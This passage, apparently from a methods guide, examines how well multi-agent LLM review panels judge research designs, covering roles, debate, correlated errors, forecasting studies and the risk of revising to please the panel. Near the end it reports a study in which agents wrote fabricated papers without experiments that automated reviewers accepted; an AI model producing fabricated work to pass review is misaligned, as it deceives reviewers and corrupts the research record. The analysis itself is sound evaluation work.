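Such a simulation would have to reproduce the experts' disagreements as well as their average verdict. Suppose a funder wants to know whether adding two reviewers would make its decisions more stable. If the simulated reviewers nearly always agree, adding two will appear to change nothing, even if two more human reviewers would change many decisions. This is a serious risk, because Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more often than humans do. Renganathan and colleagues themselves warn that AI may not capture what happens when a group of people deliberates, and that simulated outcomes can't replace evidence of what the funded scientists achieve.

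## Testing whether roles and discussion improve on a single reviewer

A four-role panel has an advantage over a single run because it reads every design four times. Averaging four runs of one reviewer would also reduce the noise in its score, so if the panel beats a single run, the researcher still doesn't know whether the theorist, methodologist, editor and devil's advocate added anything beyond repetition.

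### A fair comparison

To find out, the researcher can add one part of the panel at a time, with the same model and the same designs:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| One reviewer without a role, one run | Starting point |
| The same reviewer, four runs averaged | Repetition |
| Four roles, averaged without discussion | Roles |
| Four roles that discuss the design first | Discussion |

The reviewer without a role should still receive the four checklists, merged into one prompt. Otherwise, any gain that seems to come from the roles might come from the checklists, which anyone can use without a panel. Each version should also use the same number of calls. If discussion raises the number from four to twelve, the panel should be compared with the average of twelve runs without roles.

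The outcome can be any of the measures from earlier sections, such as correlation with the experts' average, sensitivity to planted flaws or the ICC. For planted flaws, the researcher should pool the objections from the role-free runs too, because four lists of objections nearly always cover more flaws than one list does.

A test on 60 designs can detect a large gain from roles and discussion, but not a small one. Suppose the average of the role-free reviews correlates with expert scores at 0.50 and the panel's scores correlate at 0.55. If the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.9, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to +0.15, which includes zero.

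### The effective number of reviewers

Averaging helps most when reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each of *n* reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors correlate at *r*. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

The average of *m* independent reviewers would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of reviewers:

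$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Four roles count as 4/3.4, or 1.2 reviewers, if their errors correlate at 0.8, and as 4/1.9, or 2.1 reviewers, at 0.3. Adding roles soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Roles | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

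Roles that run on one model are likely to share errors, because they have the same training and a role prompt can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The errors of a single run have three sources. Some come from the model and affect every role, some come from the wording of one prompt, and some are chance. Suppose their variances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4:

| Version | Error variance | Effective number |
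|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Four runs of one prompt | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4/4 = 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Four roles | 0.5 + 0.1/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.625 | 1.6 |

In this example, repetition accounts for four-fifths of the panel's advantage over a single run (0.30 of 0.375). The roles also contribute, and a single prompt would have to be run sixteen times to match them. These figures assume that a role prompt is no more error-prone than a neutral one, which may not be true of a devil's advocate.

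To measure *r*, a researcher needs to correlate the reviewers' errors rather than their raw scores. Two reviewers who both recognise good designs will give similar scores even if their mistakes are unrelated. If half the variance in each reviewer's scores reflects true quality and the other half is independent error, the scores correlate at 0.5. Using 0.5 as *r* in the formula would wrongly give four independent reviewers the value of 1.6.

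With expert ratings of about 60 designs, the researcher can subtract the experts' average from each role's score, correlate these differences for each of the six pairs of roles, and average the six results. The experts' average is noisy too, and its noise enters every role's differences, which makes the roles look more alike than they are. Suppose the differences have a variance of 1.0 and an average covariance of 0.5, and the noise in the experts' average has a variance of 0.2. Then

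$$r = \frac{0.5-0.2}{1.0-0.2} = 0.38$$

instead of 0.50, and the panel counts as 1.9 reviewers instead of 1.6.

The effective number doesn't reflect any error that is the same for every design, such as general leniency. Neither more roles nor more runs can correct that kind of error.

### A council that did no better than one pass

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, by Thorne, James and colleagues (March 2026), is the closest published test of a role-playing panel on research not yet carried out. It uses six proposals that computer scientists at one university had submitted to a British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The team devised 42 ways to weaken a proposal, such as inflating a budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanation of an acronym. These covered six areas: funding, timeline, competency, alignment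 with the funder's call, clarity and impact.

They compared three ways of reviewing, all with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. In the single pass, the model read the whole proposal with the funder's guidelines and gave a score from 1 to 6. In the section-by-section version, it reviewed four groups of sections separately: the research plan, the team, the resources and the ethics. The third version, the Council of Personas, had three stages:

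1. Five personas reviewed the proposal independently: a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a tech evangelist, a methodological sceptic and an impact champion.
2. The personas assessed and ranked one another's reviews without knowing who had written them.
3. A chair wrote the final review, using the rankings to give unusual comments less weight.

Three other models then voted on whether each review had criticised the planted weakness. A clear hit scored 1 and a partial or ambiguous one 0.5. The table also gives the share of clear hits in two areas, calculated from the published counts:

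| | Single pass | Council | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection score | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Clear hits, funding | 26% | 25% | 36% |
| Clear hits, impact | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| ICC of the scores | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Negative comments | 42% | 22% | 48% |

The council cost far more than the single pass and did no better. Its specialists made no visible difference even in their own areas. It had a cost analyst and an impact champion, but it caught funding and impact flaws no more often than the single reviewer did.

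The chair may be part of the reason. Its job was to play down unusual comments, which would include any problem that only one specialist noticed. The tone of the reviews fits this explanation, since the council's reviews had the smallest share of negative comments. But the evangelist and the champion may just have praised more, and the comments came from only two proposals. The detection scores cover only the final reviews, so they can't show whether the chair dropped flaws that a persona had spotted. Scoring the first-stage reviews separately would show whether it did.

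The study has no version that averages role-free runs, but the Spearman-Brown formula gives an idea of how repeatable one would have been. If each persona makes one call in each of the first two stages and the chair makes one more, the council needs eleven calls. Averaging eleven single passes would give a reliability of

$$\frac{11 \times 0.14}{1 + 10 \times 0.14} = 0.64$$

which is far above the council's 0.11. The prediction assumes that the runs vary independently, but the gap is too large for a modest violation to matter.

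Thorne and colleagues call the study exploratory because six proposals from one institution can't represent other fields or funders. The proposals were confidential, so the team needed a model that could run offline. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which is weak by current standards. The single-pass prompts often exceeded 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), a length at which models find it harder to reason about details. Splitting the proposal reduced this problem. A one-page design is too short to have it, so reviewing one section by section may help less. The result is good evidence against this council, but weaker evidence against panels that run on stronger models or combine comments differently.

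### Personas that see different evidence

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InnoEval*, report the opposite result with a system that judges research ideas. It works as follows:

1. A model breaks the idea down into its motivation, research questions and methods, and adds the experimental set-up and expected results if they are available.
2. A search agent collects related papers, web pages and code. Another agent picks out the passages that support or contradict each part of the idea.
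3. The program draws five personas at random from a pool. Each has an academic background, reviewing habits, and a level of familiarity with papers, web sources and code.
4. The program hides a random part of the evidence from each persona. How much it hides depends on the persona's familiarity with that type of source.
5. Each persona scores the idea from 0 to 10 for clarity, novelty, validity, feasibility and significance.
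6. A final agent turns the 25 scores and their explanations into one score, a decision and suggestions for revision.

Running on DeepSeek-V3.2, the system predicted whether each of 217 ideas came from a rejected, accepted or highlighted conference paper. It was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best rival system. Accuracy dropped markedly when Qiao and colleagues removed the personas.

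Qiao and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the grant study by varying the number of reviewers, both with personas and by repeating the review without them. More reviewers helped in both cases, but the gains levelled off without personas and continued with them. With only one reviewer, however, using a persona gave worse rankings of a group of ideas than using none. They attribute this to a single persona replacing the model's own bias with the persona's bias. A researcher who runs only the methodologist to save money may therefore get a worse ranking than from a plain prompt, although the methodologist's comments could still be useful.

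The ideas came from finished machine-learning papers, and the standard was the conference's decision on the whole paper. An extracted idea can include the paper's results as "expected results", and its method is the one kept after the experiments. Some decisions had been public for months before DeepSeek released the model in December 2025, so the model may have seen them in training. That could inflate accuracy with and without personas, so it casts more doubt on the 73.7% accuracy than on the comparison between the two conditions.

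It is also unclear whether the gain came from the personas' backgrounds or from masking some of the evidence. Since the masking depends on a persona's familiarity levels, removing the persona presumably removes the masking too. Masking alone could help, because reviewers who read different sources will tend to make different mistakes, even if they run on the same model. The same principle is behind random forests, which make predictions by averaging many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.

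This may explain why the two studies' results differ. The council's personas had different instructions but, as far as the description shows, worked from the same proposal, whereas InnoEval's personas also had different evidence. Two other differences could matter as much. InnoEval kept every persona's score on every criterion, while the council's chair favoured comments that the other personas ranked highly. The tasks also differed. Averaging helps with an overall judgement of quality, but a single planted flaw is caught as long as one reviewer finds it and nobody removes it from the report.

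A design panel can test these explanations separately. One version would use four reviewers without roles, each given a different random half of the related literature. If it does as well as four reviewers with both roles and different evidence, the role names add nothing. Another version would keep the roles but remove the chair and list every objection. If the panel then catches many more planted flaws with few extra false alarms, the chair was causing it to miss them.

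### What discussion can and can't add

Suppose the reminder study's four agents start with the same scores as in the earlier comparison of combining rules: 7, 4, 7 and 8. After reading one another's reasons, each moves halfway towards the mean of 6.5, so their new scores are 6.75, 5.25, 6.75 and 7.25. The agents now agree more and the mean hasn't changed, but the methodologist's score has risen above 4, so its veto no longer applies and the panel has lost its most important objection.

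Discussion makes the average score more accurate only if the agents that are wrong move further than those that are right. For example, the theorist may overlook that students choose whether to sign up, then lower its score once the methodologist points this out. But agents can also move towards whichever view is more common or more forcefully stated.

A simple majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently (the Condorcet jury theorem). If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. Discussion lets agents share information but makes their errors less independent, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much they learn from one another.

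The experiments mostly favour less discussion. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks. The systems did not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even when they used more computation. However, the models tested are now old, and benchmark questions usually have one correct answer, unlike judgements about a research design.

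#### Strict and lenient judges

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Beyond Consensus*, tested scoring directly. Six small models marked 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5. In the debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored each essay, then revised their scores over four rounds after reading each other's scores and reasons. The final score was the mean of the two. Human markers gave an average of 3.49.

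| Version | Mean score | Typical error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Strict and lenient, with discussion | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden from each other | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.40 |

The strict judge dominated the lenient one. After discussion, the mean score was well below the midpoint of the scores the two judges gave alone. Hiding the scores made the result worse, so the judges weren't simply copying each other.

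Song and colleagues mainly blame the unequal roles, and the size of the errors supports this explanation. The rankings suggest that discussion itself also did harm. The strict judge on its own ranked the essays almost as well as the neutral one, so a user could correct most of its harshness by moving the pass mark. Discussion between two neutral judges, however, lowered the rank correlation by 0.05, about two-thirds of the loss in the full debate. The pattern was much weaker on a second task, which used 700 article summaries. There, neutral discussion lowered the correlation by only 0.01.

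Giving the two roles to different models didn't solve the problem, since none of the mixed pairs had smaller errors than the best single judge. These results are another reason to keep a devil's advocate's score out of the mean, and they suggest the advocate can lower the other agents' scores as well. Larger models may be less susceptible to this.

#### Convergence without accuracy

Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared three forms of discussion with no discussion. Three small models forecast the effect of 20 events on American inflation, with five repetitions. All three forms made the wording of the agents' arguments more alike, but only one clearly brought their forecasts closer together. In that version, a judge model silenced the lowest-ranked agent in the second round, which may explain some of the convergence. The study did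 not measure whether the forecasts became more accurate, so greater agreement is no evidence of a better answer, and the same applies when a review panel reports a consensus on a design.

An extra layer of review can also add very little. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a system in which another agent gives reviewers guidance for a second review of promising ideas. On 1,680 candidate answers to difficult science questions, the probability that a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 0.629 to 0.634. The paper calls this a measurable benefit, but such a small change could easily be noise.

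Debate looks more useful when the debaters try to persuade a separate judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested this arrangement on problems in code, logic and mathematics. When the judge was capable enough, debate led to better decisions than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues its case. This supports using agents to present opposing arguments to a chair or a human. But it doesn't show that debate beats a neutral reviewer who reads the design several times, because the comparison was with a one-sided adviser.

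### Feedback from panels that debate

The experiments above mainly tested scores and answers. The best evidence on written feedback comes from *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026). Havranek and Irsova built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to beat a single pass by a frontier model. In a preregistered experiment, they took 44 meta-analyses in economics and asked each paper's authors to rank three reports on it by how useful they were for improving the paper. These authors didn't know which method had produced which report, and all the reports had the same length and template.

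The authors preferred the single pass. On average, it ranked 0.66 places higher than mad-research (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places higher than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports, the average positions were about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 for each debate tool. Paper-workshop processed about thirty times as much text as the single pass.

The result is more convincing because Havranek and Irsova had hoped for the opposite. But keeping the reviews to the same length may have put the debate tools at a disadvantage, since a panel's main strength could be finding a longer list of different problems. The papers were also already finished, and authors may not recognise valid criticism of their own work as useful.

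AI judges were a poor substitute for the authors. Gemini, the only judge whose model family hadn't written any of the reports, would have put paper-workshop first, so a developer who had tested these tools only with Gemini would have concluded that debate helps. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always placed the real journal referee's report last, while authors who remembered that report usually placed it first.

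#### RoundtableReview

*Discuss More, Comment Less* argues for discussion, using a system called RoundtableReview. Six roles, three academic and three from industry, run on the same model, GLM-5.2, and each writes up to three comments. The roles then assess one another's comments. A comment is dropped if at least three of the five other roles oppose it; otherwise, the role that wrote it may keep, revise or withdraw it. After a weighted vote, a chair writes a report with three to six recommendations.

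To test the feedback, two AI writing systems each drafted 40 papers and revised them after review. Three model judges compared the papers before and after revision, and preferred the revised version in 87.5% to 97.5% of cases when the feedback came from RoundtableReview. The more relevant comparison is with papers revised after a review by GLM-5.2 alone:

| Writing system | Judge | GLM-5.2 alone better | Panel better |
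|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| ARIS | Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 17.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8-Max | 17.5% | 55.0% |

The panel won in only two of the six comparisons. Three human judges were much more favourable to the panel than the AI judges were, the reverse of what Havranek and Irsova found with Gemini. With ARIS, the humans preferred the panel's version in 78% of their judgements and the other version in 11%. But they compared only six papers, and their kappa was 0.087, so they barely agreed with one another beyond chance.

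The developers also tested the system with parts changed or removed. Replacing the weighted vote with an equal one lowered quality modestly. Removing the discussion did more harm with PaperOrchestra than with ARIS, and its effect in direct comparisons depended on the writing system. The discussion did little to shorten the reports, which averaged 4.2 and 4.3 comments with it and 4.5 and 4.4 without it. GLM-5.2 alone made 15 to 18 comments, and the chair's limit of six recommendations probably explains most of the gap between it and the panel.

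Two features make the system hard to interpret as a test of roles. Each role searches its own sources, such as survey papers, patents or code repositories, so any gain could again come from differences in evidence rather than in roles. The rules also require each role to disagree with at least three comments, and the program relabels comments if a role disagrees with too few. Frequent disagreement therefore doesn't show that the roles judged independently.

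### Different models or different roles

Running the panel on models from several companies may give more independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independence this gives, using the formula for the effective number. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged 1,000 items in four sets. In three of the sets, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

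| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is likelier (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two answers is better (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first task, the average correlation in errors between pairs of models was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

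Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. Better voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

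These figures may be too pessimistic for a design panel because some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and models that all choose a reasonable minority answer are counted as making the same error. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. A user also can't know which model is best without a set of correct answers, so a majority vote remains reasonable when none exists. Kohli did not test personas, and the models are older than those a panel would use today.

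#### Overlapping critiques

Written criticisms overlap in a similar way. Kim and colleagues, whose figures on overlap appeared earlier, also measured how many of a human reviewer's criticisms other reviewers would have raised. One AI reviewer covered about 27%, almost the same as a second human. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, covered 46%. If the three had found problems independently, they would have covered

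$$1-(1-0.27)^3 = 61\%$$

so in this respect they were worth about two independent reviewers. Some of the shortfall could arise because certain problems are easier for everyone to spot.

The AI reviewers agreed with humans more on which parts of a paper to criticise than on what was wrong with them. Together, the three commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of the human criticisms addressed. No human had raised 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and scientists judged 82% of these correct. A panel that uses several models can therefore be useful alongside a human reviewer, even if its members make some of the same criticisms as one another.

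Reviews from real conferences show a similar pattern. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, compared reviewers' criticisms of the same paper and used a detector to flag reviews that a model had probably written or edited. At ICLR in 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Rewriting human reviews in a model's style raised overlap by less than one point, so similar wording explains only part of the gap. The detector can't identify which model a reviewer used, or whether the model wrote the review or only polished it. Still, working separately, probably with different prompts, did not fully remove the overlap. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls this a "hivemind" effect and reports less variety of perspective among AI reviewers than among humans.

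The multi-agent reviewer in *ScholarPeer* (2026) produced more varied reviews than other AI systems, though less varied than humans. It scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity between reviews, compared with up to 0.25 for the other systems and 0.43 for humans. *ScholarPeer* suggests that separate runs follow different paths through the literature and ask different questions. This fits the idea that varied evidence matters more than role names, although diverse reviews aren't necessarily accurate.

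Models from different companies differ in strictness, as their unequal penalties for disclosed AI use showed. Fujimura had Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder review five papers twice each. Gemini gave an average of 5.4 out of 10 and Muse 4.1. But both rated correctness highest of six qualities or close to it, and gave low marks for novelty, generality and clarity. Their average ratings of the research questions were almost identical, at 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. Mixing models can therefore offset a strict judge with a lenient one, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found for simpler ratings, without giving the panel a very different view of each study's strengths and weaknesses.

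#### Measuring both on the same designs

None of these studies compares different roles with different models on research designs. A researcher with expert ratings can make this comparison by running every role on every model. Four roles and four models give sixteen reviewers, and each scores all 60 designs. The researcher then calculates the average correlation of errors for pairs of reviewers that share a model but not a role, and for pairs that share a role but not a model.

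Suppose the first average is 0.7 and the second is 0.4. Four roles on one model count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3 reviewers, and one role on four models counts as 4/2.2, or about 1.8. Spreading the roles across models would be worth the effort. If both averages are near 0.7, neither adding roles nor adding models helps much, and the researcher would do better to vary the evidence each reviewer sees or to ask a human expert.

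## Choosing and revising research questions by the panel's ratings

Suppose the researcher at the college has twenty candidate questions and time for one study. The panel rates them all, and the researcher picks the one with the highest score. Whether that is a good choice depends on how closely the ratings follow merit, meaning how good each study would turn out to be if carried out.

### What the top rating is worth

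If ratings and merit are jointly normal and correlate at *r*, the expected merit of the top-rated question, in standard deviations above the average question, is

$$r \times e_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for twenty draws.

| Questions rated | Perfect ratings | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
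| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Even weak ratings beat a random choice, whose expected merit is zero. But better ratings help more than extra candidates do. Ten questions rated at *r* = 0.4 give a better winner than a hundred rated at 0.2. The formula also assumes that merit is normally distributed. If one question in a hundred is worth more than all the others together, the result depends on whether the panel recognises that one.

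The winner's rating will usually overstate its merit, because the top score tends to go to a question that is both good and lucky. Suppose the twenty ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the highest is about 7.5. If each rating is the sum of merit and an unrelated error, a correlation of 0.4 means that merit accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in the ratings. The winner's lead of 1.5 points then shrinks to

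$$0.16 \times 1.5 = 0.24$$

and its expected merit on the panel's scale is 6.24. (This is the 0.75 in the table, because merit has a standard deviation of only 0.32 points here.) Any procedure that scores candidates and keeps the best, such as Fujimura's, has the same problem. Fresh runs of the panel on the winner would expose only the part of its luck that came from random noise.

### Ideas that researchers carried out

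The direct way to estimate *r* is to carry out ideas that people have already rated. The main study of this kind used ideas from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which over 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them blind. The reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from among them. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores from 1 to 10:

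| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas' scores, although that difference is not significant when each idea counts once. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't explain the result by itself, because it should have lowered the human ideas' scores for novelty and excitement too.

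Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rarely examined the experimental design. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI ideas tended to include expensive evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones in six projects. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

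The study also casts doubt on expert ratings as a standard. The experts' overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few projects, the 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.48 to 0.32 and −0.32 to 0.57. If 0.16 were the true value, choosing the experts' favourite among twenty ideas would raise the expected score after execution by only 0.3 standard deviations over a random choice, and a panel that reproduced the experts' ratings exactly would do no better.

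These ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, and the value of such an idea depends largely on whether it beats existing methods. A sound trial of text reminders can be useful whatever the result, so ratings of its design may hold up better after the trial is run. The AI ideas also came from a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The final scores were again opinions, this time about short papers.

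A funder who wants to measure *r* for its own panel would have to run some low-rated designs too. Suppose ratings and merit correlate at 0.4 across all designs. Among the top-rated quarter, the correlation would be only about 0.21, so a funder who looked only at funded studies would underestimate *r*. Funding a few designs chosen at random avoids this.

### Forecasting the results of AI experiments

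Researchers can also ask a model to predict an experiment's result and then compare the prediction with the actual result. This test is more objective than a second round of reviews.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models and experts could tell which of two methods from the same paper had worked better, given descriptions of both. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Choosing the best expert for each topic once the results were known raised the human figure to 60.0%. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished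 ideas from the project by Si and colleagues, which it can't have seen in training.

Models without this special training did no better than guessing at the time, but they have improved since. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), GPT-5 picked the better method in 61.1% of pairs built from public leaderboards. A much smaller model trained on such pairs reached 77.1%.

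In the newest test, models predict the size of the effect. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to working programs for eight machine-learning tasks. They ran the changed programs, then asked five models to predict each new score without seeing the result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best over the 269 ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the real changes (49% shared variance), so by the formula above, the idea it rates highest should yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The expected share of the gain was 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for Kimi K3.

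A panel that rates one-page plans will probably do worse than this. Bansal and colleagues gave the models the existing program, its score and the exact change to the code, and the three strongest models predicted less accurately without the code. They also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so the ideas' effects varied more than those of sincere proposals would. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance on one task and 39% on another. All five models underestimated large changes.

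Bansal and colleagues did not test human forecasters, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people on a related skill, choosing which experiments to run. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments one after another, and a separate agent did the programming. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Opus 5.5 saw each result before choosing the next experiment, and a panel that rates twenty untested questions gets no such feedback. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, a precaution that the model Fable 5.1 rarely took.

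### Forecasting the results of social science

Language models have done well at predicting the results of survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, work since published in *Nature*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

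Two narrower studies support the same conclusion. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of one large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved groups. The simulations got the direction of the effects right, but how closely they matched people varied with the task.

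*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the study closest to design review. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, with web search turned off, and used only results that became public after each model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Longer plans led to more accurate forecasts. Vivalt compared the models with these simple rules and with past meta-analyses, but did not ask human forecasters about the same studies.

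Such a forecast could help the researcher choose a sample size for the reminder study. For the same 80% chance of detection, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² students, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. That is about 100 students per group for an effect of 0.4, but 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. If the model forecasts 0.1, the researcher learns before starting that 200 students in total are far too few. An exaggerated forecast would make the study too small, because doubling the expected effect cuts the calculated sample to a quarter.

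#### Why a forecast is a different judgement

A good forecasting record is weak evidence that a panel can judge designs, because a model can predict a study's result without recognising that the result will not answer the research question. In the original reminder study, students chose whether to sign up. A model could correctly forecast that those who signed up would attend more often, but that result would not show whether reminders affect attendance.

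A predictable result may even count against a study. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only slightly changes what a forecast already suggested, and whether they should attempt more ambitious projects. A panel that scored designs by how confidently it predicted success would favour the studies that teach the least. In tests of new AI methods, the result is a better guide to an idea's merit, because people usually want the method that works best.

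It also matters whether a forecaster's confidence matches its accuracy. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, human experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they thought only an experiment could settle. The models' accuracy showed no such link to their own judgements of predictability. Vivalt's results are more favourable, because the models' stated ranges contained the true effect about as often as they should have, and their errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. The two studies differ too much in their fields and questions to say which result a design panel would resemble.

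### Revising until the panel approves

If the author revises a research question in response to the panel's ratings, the panel's score is no longer an independent measure of the question's quality.

The simplest problem is repeated chances. In the record of five runs, the reminder study passed twice, so its chance of passing a single run is about 40%. If the researcher resubmits it with trivial changes and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing within five attempts is

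$$1 - 0.6^5 = 92\%$$

Averaging several runs for each version largely solves this. It doesn't help with edits that appeal to the model every time.

Suppose possible edits vary in how much they improve the study, with variance $\sigma^2_M$, and in how much they please the panel for irrelevant reasons, with variance $\sigma^2_A$. If the two effects are independent, normal and zero on average, then an edit that raises the score by one point improves the study by an average of

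$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A}$$

points. With variances of 0.1 and 0.3, that is a quarter of a point. The share is probably higher at first, when the author can still repair an obvious flaw such as self-selection. Once the real flaws are gone, most of the remaining edits change only the design's appeal.

There is good evidence that scores can rise without any improvement in the research. In *LLM-REVal*, polishing the text was enough to raise them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a more extreme test, BadScientist, in which agents wrote fabricated papers without doing any experiments. The automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some noted concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Unlike most authors, these agents set out to deceive. But an honest author who keeps whichever version scores best can also gradually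 raise the score without improving the research, and not notice.

### Training a model on the panel's verdict

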